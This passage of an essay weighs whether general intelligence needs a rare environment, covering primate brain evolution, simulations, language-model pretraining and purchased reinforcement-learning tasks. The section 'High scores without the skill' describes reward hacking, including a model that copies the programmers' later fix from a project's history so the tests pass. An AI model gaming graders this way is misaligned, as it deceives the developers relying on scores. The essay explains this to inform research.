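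Grabowski and colleagues then found effects of both diet and social life. They objected that the usual statistical method treats species as fully adapted to a new way of life as soon as they adopt it, so they used a method that lets brains adapt slowly. In their main sample of 128 species, those with more complex social lives had larger brains, and those that ate mostly leaves had smaller ones. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation in brain size that remained after accounting for body mass. Since body mass explains around 80% of the total variation, these three factors explain about 6% of it.

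Because so little is left to explain, small choices in the analysis can change the results. In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) tested every combination of six common predictors across 40 species, so each predictor appeared in 32 statistical models. Fruit was a significant predictor of total brain size in 26 of the 32, and female group size in only 4. When they repeated this for the neocortex alone, female group size was significant in all 32 and fruit in none. They also reran DeCasien's analysis with updated data on diet and other predictors, and the effect of fruit was no longer significant. With different brain measurements, the effect of group size became significant. They conclude that the evidence does not justify singling out any of these explanations as the main one.

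Later studies have not settled the matter. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found that brain size in primates was consistently associated with diet, with some evidence of a link to social life, while in carnivores the clearest association was with home range size. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* reports that species that travel further each day have larger brains, and that two regions involved in planning and self-control are also larger in these species. Population density, a rough measure of social complexity, mattered about as much as travel for one region but had no significant effect on the other. If different pressures enlarge different parts of the brain, an explanation of total brain size may miss the changes that matter for general intelligence.

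The direction of cause is also uncertain. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that brains which grew for some other reason might have made life in larger groups possible. Even a full explanation of why fruit-eating monkeys have bigger brains than leaf-eating ones might not extend to humans. We are the only species in these samples that does science, so we can't learn what it took to evolve that ability by comparing the others.

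### Evolving a human brain on a computer

Simulations can vary conditions that our ancestors met only once. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses part of its share to learn and remember skills, which bring in more energy. She uses these skills on four kinds of challenge: getting food alone, getting it with a partner, outwitting another individual, and teaming up with a partner to outwit another pair. The researchers took the energy needs of brains and bodies mostly from published measurements, then varied the mixture of challenges until the adults that evolved matched modern women in brain and body size.

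The best match had 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups and no competition between individuals. These figures are shares of the challenges that the simulated females faced, not measures of how much each contributed to human brain growth. In the model, only the ecological challenges drove brain growth. Cooperation made brains smaller, because a female who could rely on her partner's skill saved energy by growing less brain. Competition could set off an arms race, but it either produced brains that were too big on bodies that were too small, or made food so hard to get that growing a brain stopped being worthwhile.

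In the model, each further bit of skill brings in less extra energy than the last. Another condition for human-sized brains to evolve was that this decline be slow. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could slow it, since a child surrounded by knowledgeable adults does not soon run out of useful things to learn. McElreath replies that this is speculation because the model doesn't include culture. He adds that some results are sensitive to details such as how skill translates into reproductive success.

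The 2018 version calculated only the endpoint of evolution. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, modelled the whole trajectory. He started with females of roughly australopithecine size, then reduced the share of cooperative challenges, increased the share of ecological ones and made the returns from learning last longer. Adult brains evolved from about 0.6 kg to about 1.3 kg, the size of a modern woman's.

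He makes the surprising claim that the model contained no direct selection for brain size. Selection acted directly only on the number of mature egg follicles in the ovaries, and the brain grew as a by-product because the same genetic changes tended to increase both. As González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge, nothing else could have been under direct selection, because the model assumes that everyone has the same chance of surviving and that fertility depends only on follicles. Cleverness still mattered, because the brain had to help bring in the energy from which the follicles grew. Similarly, looking six moves ahead helps a chess program that is rewarded only for winning.

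A less publicised result bears more closely on the hard paths hypothesis. When González-Forero kept the human conditions but started from a different ancestral genotype, females evolved to have no brain. They reproduced early and briefly, and then their bodies shrank. Human-sized brains evolved under these conditions only if the population started with genes that produced a large body. When he gave the genotype that had led to brain loss only ecological challenges, brains expanded. Whether the human conditions selected for large brains therefore depended on the starting genotype, and for this one, adding social challenges prevented brain expansion.

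*Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) reports that among primates, changes in body size seem to precede changes in brain size. This fits the idea that large bodies came first, but the order alone doesn't show that bigger bodies made bigger brains possible.

The simulation's final brain and body sizes match those of six human species well, but the researchers chose the mixtures of challenges to produce that match. The history it simulates is less convincing. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared it with fossils and found that the simulated Neanderthals reached their full brain size too early, while the brains of simulated *Homo habilis*, an early human species, swung between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before settling. The best independent support for the simulation comes from stone tools. In the model, the returns from learning must improve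 some time after *Homo erectus* and before *Homo heidelbergensis*, which is about when the tools suggest that people began to build on the knowledge of earlier generations.

### Conditions that paid for intelligence, and conditions that made it affordable

A change of conditions can favour a bigger brain by making it more useful or less of a burden on the animal. Engineers don't need to copy the conditions that only reduced the burden, because they can supply an artificial brain with chips and electricity.

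Fruit might have selected for intelligence, or it might have helped provide the energy for larger brains. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, her account of the 2017 study, DeCasien suggests that fruit demands more thought than leaves because it grows in scattered places, ripens at different times and often has a protective skin that must be removed. She also notes that fruit is richer food, which helps to fuel a large brain. Grabowski and colleagues lean towards the energy explanation, since leaves take a lot of energy to digest. If they are right, a designer who filled a virtual forest with scattered, hard-to-peel fruit would be copying the wrong feature of our ancestors' world.

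Most of the conditions on Ngo's list could likewise have worked in both ways.

| Condition | How it may have made intelligence pay | How it may have made a large brain affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Cooked meat | Hunting and keeping a fire going take skill | Each meal yields more energy |
| Large groups | There are more people to outwit, win over and learn from | Members share food and protect one another |
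| Long childhood | There is time to learn skills that pay off later | Parents feed the child while its brain grows |
| Teaching | Good learners gain more | Learners avoid some of the cost of trial and error |
| Dexterous fingers | A clever idea can become a tool | Easier access to rich food |
| Vocal ability | Plans and knowledge can pass between people | Little obvious effect |

Ngo meant to set aside influences that worked mainly by enlarging the brain, so the calories in cooked meat are an odd entry on his list. Engineers don't need to reproduce them. Fingers and voices are harder to dismiss because they let our ancestors put their intelligence to use, and an artificial learner will need some equivalent if its environment is to reward new ideas.

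In the simulated arms races, competition failed to produce human brains partly because the competitors could no longer get enough energy to make brain growth worthwhile. Software agents don't starve when they lose, so we may learn little from this failure about whether competition could make them more intelligent.

However, biological limits may also have helped select for general intelligence. Ngo suggests that the limited storage capacity of DNA might have worked like regularisation, pushing animals away from narrow solutions because their genomes had no room for a separate instinct for everything. The large amount of energy neurons use could have had a similar effect. If so, an engineer who removed every limit would also remove a pressure towards generality, and might have to replace it with an artificial one.

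Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, try to turn hypotheses about human origins into advice for designers of training environments. They observe that most experiments on cooperation between artificial agents use situations that call for altruism or tempt the agents to cheat. On one hypothesis, our ancestors' cooperation began instead with joint foraging, in which everyone did better by taking part. Studying joint foraging is a sensible suggestion, but the biology is not yet good enough for designers to rely on. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, cooperation made brains smaller, so a designer who trusted the model would remove the feature that Nisioti and Moulin-Frier recommend studying.

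### A free brain for every species

Ngo proposes a thought experiment that removes the physical drawbacks of having more neurons. The members of an animal species get as many neurons as a human has, without their brains becoming bigger or heavier or using more energy. Their bodies keep their present form, so only the design and contents of their brains can evolve, and they live away from humans for about a hundred million years. If this were done to different species, how many would become intelligent enough to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws? Many should if easy paths are common, but few if they are rare.

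Ngo expects that few species would evolve general intelligence even if extra neurons had no drawbacks. He thinks almost every species would gain some narrow abilities, because its current brain size would probably no longer be the best one, but most would face little selection pressure to go further. An octopus has eight flexible arms but lives mostly alone and usually dies before its young could learn anything from it. Dolphins are social and have varied calls, but their flippers are poor at making tools. A smarter wolf would catch more deer until it had as much as it could eat, and after that more intelligence might bring it little benefit. Ngo adds that language may not be very useful even to most social animals, since none of them has even a rudimentary one.

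Out of many thousands of species, apes, some monkeys, elephants and perhaps parrots and crows seem the most likely to evolve general intelligence if given extra neurons with no drawbacks. This is a guess about which ways of life would reward more thought, since nobody can run the experiment. If only a few species would succeed, then a shortage of neurons was not the main obstacle for the others, and giving an artificial network more neurons might not be enough either.

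Real bodies evolve along with brains, and our ancestors' hands changed as they came to depend on tools. The rules make success harder by preventing Ngo's dolphins from ever evolving fingers. AI developers don't have this restriction, since they can give a learner any virtual body they like.

Ngo admits that even a high success rate among our relatives would be hard to interpret. Suppose general intelligence requires a form of sexual selection that is very rare among possible forms of life but happened to arise in an early ancestor of all mammals. Half of all mammal species might then pass the test, and we would conclude that easy paths are common, even though every success depended on the same accident. Chimpanzees are an extreme case, because whatever allowed humans to become generally intelligent would probably allow chimpanzees to as well.

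### Why not elephants?

A commenter on Ngo's post summarised the argument using elephants. They are long-lived, social mammals with huge brains and a trunk for handling objects, and their environment was not very different from ours. Yet they did not become as intelligent as humans, so getting the environment right might be tricky.

Ngo corrected this, claiming that elephants would not have reached human-level intelligence even with much more time. That they have not reached it yet is little evidence for this claim, because if they had reached it first, they would now be asking the same question about primates.

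A hypothetical example shows why he is right. Suppose 20 lineages were all certain to reach human-level intelligence, each at a random moment within the same 60 million years. On average, the first would arrive nearly 3 million years before the second, which is ample time to crowd out the rest. So we would expect to be the only species with human-level intelligence even if 20 lineages could evolve it.

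To learn anything from elephants, we would need to know whether they are still evolving greater general intelligence. If each small improvement in an elephant's general intelligence would bring it more food or more calves, selection can keep increasing that intelligence, and elephants are just evolving slowly. If they already cope so well that further improvement would gain them nothing, they are at a local peak. Their present abilities are compatible with both possibilities. Ngo adds that the elephant's environment is not a random sample, since it has a lot in common with ours.

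### How much of the human lead is culture?

Scientific achievement may be a misleading measure of the intelligence that evolution produced. People with brains much like ours lived for more than a hundred thousand years before anyone did advanced mathematics. The main change over that time was in the knowledge that each generation inherited. A child who grew up alone on an island would be unlikely to invent numerals, let alone algebra.

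The strongest reply to Ngo's argument is that evolution may only have had to make an ape somewhat better at learning from others, not build a brain that could do science. Knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations could then have supplied most of the breadth we now admire. In that case, the biological step could have been fairly small, and comparing a modern engineer with a chimpanzee would greatly exaggerate it.

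Culture might also explain the apparent coincidence. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) model how culture could drive the growth of brains along with changes in social life and in the timing of childhood and adulthood. In a process like this, a larger group holds more knowledge, more knowledge makes a bigger brain and a longer childhood worthwhile, and better learners add to the knowledge. Several items on Ngo's list would then result from a single process. If each of the ten conditions occurs in one lineage in five, and all are independent, they would coincide in about 1 lineage in 10 million. If six of them follow from one of the others, only four have to arise independently, and all ten would coincide in 1 lineage in 625.

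But the process has to start somehow. Byrnes pointed out that language poses a chicken-and-egg problem, since speaking is useless without listeners who try to understand, and listeners have nothing to understand until someone speaks. Similarly, the abilities needed to build a technological society may bring no advantage to an animal that doesn't already live in one. He suspected that such problems were why human-like intelligence took so long to evolve. Ngo liked the point and edited his post to reflect it.

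Access to culture is not enough by itself either. A pet dog lives among people who talk, read and use tools, and it learns to respond to some of their words, but it does not learn to talk or read. A learner has to be able to use what the culture offers, and we do not know how much our ancestors' brains had to change to make that possible.

The cultural explanation doesn't undermine Ngo's claim about natural habitats, because only one lineage is known to have built up knowledge on this scale. But it changes what a designer has to reproduce. If the main obstacle was the lack of a large store of knowledge worth learning, developers can get past it without recreating the savannah, since people have already written much of that knowledge down. If the main obstacle was instead evolving a brain that could make general use of such knowledge, those texts help only once a learner has developed that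 ability.

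## Is predicting human text an easy path?

Language models train on a large share of what people have written. During pretraining, a model can improve its score only by predicting the next fragment of text more accurately. This task is broader than chess because the knowledge needed changes from one sentence to the next, and the text covers almost every subject people have thought about.

### What the next word depends on

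Consider three unfinished passages:

- "The keys to the old piano …"
- "Three tickets at £14 each came to £…"
- "Anna left her purse in the drawer. While she was out, Ben moved it to the cupboard. When she came home, she looked for it in the …"

A predictor has to match the verb to "keys", although "piano" is nearer, to continue the first example with "are". Predicting the ticket price requires multiplication. In the story about Anna, the purse is in the cupboard but she believes it is in the drawer, so the predictor has to keep her beliefs separate from the facts.

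The loss on each word depends on how likely the model thought that word was:

loss = −log₂(probability the model gave to the word that followed)

If a model cannot predict whether Anna will try the drawer or the cupboard, it gives each a probability of 50%, and its loss is 1 bit. Keeping track of her beliefs might let it give "drawer" 95%, which cuts the loss to 0.07 bits.

Knowledge of grammar, prices, contract law and other people's motives all lowers the same loss on text, whereas chess rewards only skill at chess. Nobody had to write a psychology test to reward an understanding of motives. A system with broad abilities should therefore predict text much better than a narrow one, and an easy path to general intelligence must end with general systems having that kind of advantage.

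Predicting text also offers many intermediate rewards. A model that can only double numbers predicts slightly better than one that can't do arithmetic, and one that can multiply small numbers does better still. Lenski and colleagues had to reward simpler operations before their digital organisms evolved EQU, but nobody has to add such rewards to text prediction.

But some skills improve prediction much more than others. If one word in a thousand depends on somebody's mistaken belief, learning to track beliefs lowers the average loss by less than 0.001 bits per word, whereas grammar affects nearly every word. Training mostly favors whatever lowers the loss fastest, so a model could learn grammar, facts and style, then make very slow progress on anything that requires careful reasoning. Even if the best possible predictor of text would have to be generally intelligent, training might stop far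 short of producing one.

A model is unlikely to get a low loss by memorising most of its training text. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that one version of Meta's language model Llama 3 has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By his calculation, its weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per token, or one yes-or-no answer for every 14 tokens. His guest, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls what the model retains a "hazy recollection" of the documents.

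A language model has limited capacity, so a rule that helps with millions of sentences is a better use of it than a copy of one sentence. Ngo similarly suggests that the small capacity of DNA pushed animals towards general solutions. A model that reads each passage only once also has to predict it before learning from it, so the training loss measures performance on new text. Neither fact guarantees general intelligence, because a model could fill its capacity with many shallow rules, and new text mostly resembles old text.

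### GPT-3 and the trouble with being the first to speak

GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the same year as Ngo's post. It could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although it had been trained only to predict text and nobody had designed the internet to teach this ability.

The hard paths hypothesis had been one of Shah's main reasons for expecting AGI later than others who thought deep learning would lead to it. He wrote that GPT-3 showed "quite a lot of generality". This made him think it more likely that designing an environment would not be too hard, so he moved his AGI forecasts earlier. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

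He did not abandon the hypothesis, though. He found it plausible that models trained only on language would stop improving before they could reason. He saw GPT-3's fluency, arguably without any ability to reason, as the same type of evidence as Deep Blue's success at chess, although significantly weaker. Both systems did well at a task that people associated with intelligence but lacked something people expected to come with it.

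Later progress in reasoning doesn't refute his prediction, which concerned text alone, because developers had added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

The chicken-and-egg problem Byrnes described suggests why a model might acquire language much more easily than our ancestors did. Speakers and listeners need each other, so the first animal with a talent for language gains almost nothing from it.

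Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brain capable of language costs an animal 1 unit of fitness and would bring it 10 units if everyone around it could communicate too. If only a share p of its neighbours can, then

net gain = 10p − 1

When 1 neighbour in 100 can communicate, the animal loses 0.9 units, and selection removes the ability. The ability starts to spread only when more than 1 neighbour in 10 has it. The fitness landscape therefore has a valley between a population that can't communicate and one that can. Relatives might help a population cross it, since they share genes and often live together, but the crossing could still take a very long time.

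A model doesn't have to make that transition, because fluent writers produced nearly all of its training text. Training on text from a technological society also rewards abilities that would be of little use to an animal outside one. Byrnes thought GPT-3 had shown that a system surrounded by human language will develop a wide range of human-like concepts if language is an important target for prediction.

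His argument explains why one barrier is missing, but there may be others, and Ngo still wasn't sure that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason along with its concepts. The success of language models since then is consistent with three different conclusions. Text may have been an easy path, and a cheap one. Or it may be a very unusual environment, because it records the work of minds that were already general. In that case, general intelligence evolved once by the hard path, and developers copied the result. Or language models may be extremely broad imitators, in which case nobody has found the path to general intelligence yet.

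### Was the path easy all along?

The case for an easy path starts with how little preparation the environment needed. People wrote web pages, manuals and novels for their own reasons, developers collected them, and a general-purpose network learned from them to translate, summarise and write programs. Silver and Sutton (2025) have little sympathy for this approach, but in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* they credit language models with a "sweeping level of generality" and contrast it with the narrow successes of agents trained in simulators. Silver knows those successes firsthand, having led the work on AlphaGo.

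Patel argues in *Richard Sutton* that a network would have to build a model of the world to predict trillions of tokens. He also thinks that models are generalising more widely. Early language models failed at basic sums, later ones could do addition in general, and by 2025 a model could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires many different techniques.

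Karpathy distinguishes the knowledge a network gains in pretraining from the intelligence it gains when patterns in the text lead it to form small internal algorithms. He describes an experiment in which researchers gave a transformer pairs of numbers that lay on a straight line and had it continue the sequence. The network learned to fit the line to the examples, and its weights seemed to carry out something like gradient descent while it was in use. So training on prediction can produce a procedure for learning as well as a store of facts. However, that network was trained on pairs of numbers, and Karpathy says nobody really knows how models trained on internet text learn from examples in their prompts.

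This is a good argument that text offers a favourable path to many abilities, but a weak one for the easy paths hypothesis, which says that *many* environments do. Researchers had tried board games, Atari games, StarCraft and simulated worlds before text worked this well. Karpathy now calls the field's years of reinforcement learning in games "a bit of a misstep".

In his own, more ambitious project at OpenAI, part of a programme called Universe, he tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. This was much closer to useful human work than any game, but he says it failed because an agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of producing at least one success to learn from. If random key-pressing succeeds once in a million attempts, that chance falls to about 1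 in 16,000.

Developers now train agents to use computers by starting from a language model, which succeeds often enough for the rewards to have an effect. Earlier agents that had not first learned from text made little progress with reinforcement learning in the same environment. Networks and training methods have also improved since then, so learning from text may not explain all of the difference. Still, the change suggests that many environments were not easy paths on their own, and that there is something special about text.

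### Copying what evolution found

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, explains what is special about pretraining by calling it "our crappy evolution". Sutton argues that AI should learn from experience as animals do. Karpathy replies that animals do not start from nothing, because evolution has already given their brains a powerful starting point. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could not do if it had to discover running by twitching its muscles at random.

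An artificial network with billions of parameters has the same cold-start problem. Karpathy says developers are not going to repeat evolution, but they can train a network to imitate an enormous number of internet documents, which brings it to a point where reinforcement learning can begin to work. He calls the resulting networks "ghosts" instead of animals because they are distilled from human documents and did not grow up in the world.

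On this account, the hard paths hypothesis could be entirely correct. Producing people who could write physics textbooks took natural selection and then thousands of generations of culture. Predicting those textbooks is a much shorter path, but it exists only because that long process had already produced them.

Yann LeCun's research on video supports this account, though he uses it to argue for something else. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that he had spent 15 years trying to build systems that learn how the world behaves from data such as video. He said he had essentially failed for the first ten because he was trying to predict every pixel. If you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, you can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction. A network that has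 to predict the whole picture uses its capacity on such details.

Models can be trained to predict either text or video, and video contains far more data about the physical world. A writer who reports that a pen fell leaves out the direction, the light and the texture of the carpet, and keeps mostly what another person would find worth knowing. If this selection is why text works so well, its value as an environment depends on the minds that selected its contents. LeCun concludes instead that the learner should change. His systems now predict an abstract summary of what comes next and ignore unpredictable details.

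Patel objected to comparing pretraining with evolution. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must have supplied a method of acquiring knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Pretraining supplies a great deal of knowledge directly. Karpathy partly agreed, but replied that pretraining also builds internal algorithms and that the knowledge might even be a handicap. He said that agents built on language models are bad at going beyond the kinds of things that exist on the internet, and might do better if they remembered less. He would like researchers to find ways to remove the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

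This concession matters because a general system has to cope with unfamiliar kinds of task. If Karpathy is right, pretraining copied only part of what evolution produced, along with a lot of other material.

People are generally intelligent partly because they copy each other so well. Patel mentions the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to live by hunting seals in the Arctic. A hunter has to make bait, find the seal and process the meat to avoid being poisoned, and each generation learned these steps by imitating its elders and making small changes. Sutton does not dispute this history, but he considers imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that humans share with other animals.

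A model trained only on text can't test what it has copied by acting on it, as hunters can by going hunting. Text also records the results of thinking more fully than the process. For example, a published proof usually leaves out the failed attempts.

Silver and Sutton illustrate the danger with a history of physics. An agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by testing predictions against the world. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that only imitates human reasoning will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Physics World (2025) reports that Silver made a related point in Heidelberg in September 2025, saying that giving a machine what humans already know does not answer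 the question of how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

They propose that agents learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards measured in the world, such as exam results or the strength of a new material. They think that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a powerful enough foundation. In effect, they expect the real world to be an easy path. They mention an argument that pursuing even one simple reward in a complex environment may require a wide range of skills. But even if a wide range of skills would help an agent earn the reward, there may be no small steps that lead to those skills. Bacteria have pursued a single reward in the real world for billions of years without developing the ability to do science.

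The limited supply of human text may not matter if developers need it only once. In an October 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. The comparison holds only if text gives models enough of a head start for the next stage of learning to work.

### Broad imitation

Sutton rejects that assumption. He told Patel that predicting what people say is "mimicking things that have a model of the world: people", which doesn't give the predictor such a model. In his view, a language model's training gives it no goal in the world and no feedback on whether what it says is right, and its weights don't change when something unexpected happens in a conversation. *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, by a researcher who chose to work on learning from interaction instead, makes a similar complaint, that a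 language model can "know everything without learning anything".

Patel replied that a model can notice a mistake while working through a problem and try another approach, which looks like adapting to a surprise even though no weights change. The argument about goals is also weaker once developers add reinforcement learning. Richens and colleagues proved, for a simplified world, that an agent which reliably achieves a wide range of goals that take many steps must contain a world model, however it was trained. The question is then whether agents built on language models can achieve such goals, and the fact that they began as imitators doesn't settle it.

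Sutton's argument about generalisation is harder to answer. He says that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it is given, but nothing in it selects for solutions that also work elsewhere. When a network solves a whole class of mathematical problems, there may have been only one solution to find, and he does not count finding it as generalisation. When several solutions fit and some generalise better than others, he thinks people have to adjust the system until it finds one that generalises well.

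But believers in easy paths are looking for an environment in which only a general solution works. If text and mathematics leave a network no other way to succeed, they are such environments, whatever we call the result. Sutton's argument therefore makes generality depend on the environment, much as Ngo's does. Sutton also points out that language models' successes are difficult to interpret, because the models have trained on so much material that nobody can be sure which problems are new to them.

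He also argues from history. AlphaGo started with records of human games, and AlphaZero surpassed it without using any. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models in the same way. He says that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be harmful but in practice always has been, perhaps because researchers become attached to it. Karpathy answers that Go is a simple, closed environment, like a harder version of noughts and crosses. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because every game ended quickly with a winner. The Universe agents also began with random actions, but they made no progress.

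LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI because of what text leaves out. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that about a million nerve fibres from each eye carry roughly one byte per second each. That comes to about 10^14 bytes of visual data, roughly as much as all the text used to pretrain a large language model. A person would need 400,000 years to read that much text.

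The calculation shows that children receive a lot of data, but not that they need it. People blind from birth receive almost no visual data and are as generally intelligent as anyone else. Much of the visual data is also redundant, since one moment looks much like the next. Counting bytes therefore doesn't establish that contact with the physical world matters, though LeCun could still be right that it does, since touch and movement might supply what vision does not.

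His other evidence is that machines remain poor at physical tasks. In a lecture in April 2026, he described language systems as "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In Seoul that October, he said that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, while any teenager could learn to drive with a few hours of practice. He said language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

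This argument has the same form as Ngo's argument about chess. People thought language required general intelligence, but a system mastered it and still could not do things that any teenager can. The comparison with a teenager is a little unfair, though, because by LeCun's own figures a new driver has already spent tens of thousands of hours watching the world.

LeCun makes exceptions for programming and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is the substance of the reasoning. These exceptions are large, because a system that could do most programming and mathematics would be much broader than AlphaGo and could help with the research needed to overcome its other weaknesses. He told Gamble that current models would "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence, but in June 2026 he allowed that better language models could be one path, though "a slow way", according to Observer's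 *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). He has a stake in the question, since his company, AMI Labs, had raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative. Even for his own approach, his most optimistic prediction is that researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path.

### What came from text, and what came later?

To choose between these accounts, we need to know how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining and how much from later training. We can't tell from the finished systems, because developers use both. An ability that first appears after reinforcement learning may be new, or the pretrained model may already have had it but used it unreliably.

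AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Silver and Sutton say it started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning, with software checking its work. They take this as evidence for learning from experience, but the human proofs it started with came from people who already knew which statements were worth proving.

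They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that a model given only the right incentives developed advanced problem-solving strategies by itself. That model had already been pretrained on text. Both examples fit Patel's suggestion that imitation lets a system get some answers right, and rewards can then improve it. Neither shows what the same rewards would have achieved with a network that had never been trained on human work.

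The failure of Universe is the closest thing here to a test without pretraining. Together with the difficulty of learning from video, it seems to me to favour the view that developers copied a path evolution had already found. If most rich environments were easy paths, starting from text would not have made so much difference. The view that language models are only imitators is harder to assess from how they learned, because it depends on how well they handle tasks unlike anything in their training, including the later stages.

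A more direct experiment would give pretrained and untrained networks of the same design the same reinforcement learning, then test both on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Developers could also test whether a system can go beyond the people it copied by pretraining a model only on text from before 1900, letting it learn from experiments, and checking whether it arrived at any physics that people discovered later. Success would be strong evidence against the echo chamber, but failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1900 and a model trained on so little might fail even if copying can lead to general intelligence.

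## Does training on many purpose-built tasks produce general ability?

After a language model has learned from text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning (RL) on purpose-built tasks. In 2020 few people expected such tasks to run short. The writer Gwern Branwen, commenting on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, doubted that environments were holding anyone back. He went through the field's unsolved problems and found none that more environments would fix. He argued that researchers had not failed at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge because they lacked other Atari games, and that OpenAI's Universe had given its agents plenty to do. He doubted that many researchers would name a lack of unsolved environments as their biggest problem. He also questioned whether the field would ever have so much computing power that its main difficulty would be inventing harder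 tasks to use it on.

Ngo thought that training on many purpose-built tasks might produce general ability, and he made this point by asking what researchers would do with 10,000 times as much compute. He also thought the field was running out of high-profile challenges like Go and StarCraft.

Six years later, Branwen's question sounds less rhetorical. Early in 2026, Barber and Denain reported in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI on interviews with 18 people at AI developers and at companies that sell them environments. They describe creating tasks and environments as a key bottleneck. According to a news report they cite, Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Compute still costs far more. OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on it in 2026 for research and development alone.

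This may not be the shortage that Ngo described. Sales figures don't show whether developers want more tasks because every batch makes their models more general, or because each batch teaches one more narrow skill and there are many jobs to cover.

### What developers buy

In this trade, an "environment" is the software in which a model acts, along with the actions open to it. A task is an instruction plus a grader, which is a program or a second model that scores the result. (Elsewhere in this discussion, "environment" covers both, since the score matters as much as the software.)

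One of Barber and Denain's examples is a copy of the Airbnb website, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates. The model receives a description of each page and navigates by clicking and typing, and the grader checks its answer. For programming, the environment is often a copy of a real software project with a known bug, and the grader runs the project's tests to check whether the model fixed it. A copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one task.

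Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to several interviewees, and rare, complex ones can reach $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if none of the money went to the software around them. DeepMind's AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks, but a program generated them by combining landscapes with games.

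Programs can also make tasks from work that people have already done, though much of that work is unusable. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) describes a project that began with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to shared code. A change qualified only if it made some failing tests pass and broke nothing that had worked before. After all the filtering, 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than 5%. Another method plants bugs in working code, which can supply as many tasks as anyone wants, but the bugs are less varied than real mistakes. Kourabi and Patel observe that pretraining had the whole internet to draw on, and that nothing comparable yet exists for RL.

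### High scores without the skill

Barber and Denain's interviewees saw quality control as the main limit on scale. One founder said that finding experts to write tasks is not that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Contractors may secretly use a language model to write the tasks. A researcher at one lab complained that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful.

A bad task also wastes the compute used to train on it. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, so a worthless task bought for $200 can waste twelve times its price in compute.

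Interviewees cared about a task's resistance to reward hacking more than about any other quality. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may search the project's later history for the programmers' own fix and copy it. All the tests pass, so training makes that behaviour more likely. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of checking, and it remained a top priority in early 2026 even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

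Reward hacking matters for the hard paths hypothesis because every loophole lets a narrow solution earn a perfect score. This removes the advantage of a more capable system, and the loophole is often easier to find than the real solution. The hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes had found such a loophole in their simulated physics. If the graders are poorly designed, a developer who builds 100,000 tasks to reward broad competence may end up rewarding systems for finding the answer key instead.

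### What 64 attempts can teach

A task with a perfect grader still teaches nothing if it is much too hard or much too easy. In a common family of training methods, the model attempts the same task several times and the trainer compares the results. Each attempt receives an "advantage", for which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula:

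advantage = (score − average score) ÷ (standard deviation of the scores + a tiny constant)

The trainer makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts, and each scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. If only one succeeds, the average score is 1/64 and the standard deviation is about 0.124. The successful attempt then has an advantage of about 7.9, while each of the 63 failures has an advantage of about −0.13. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards what it did in the successful attempt.

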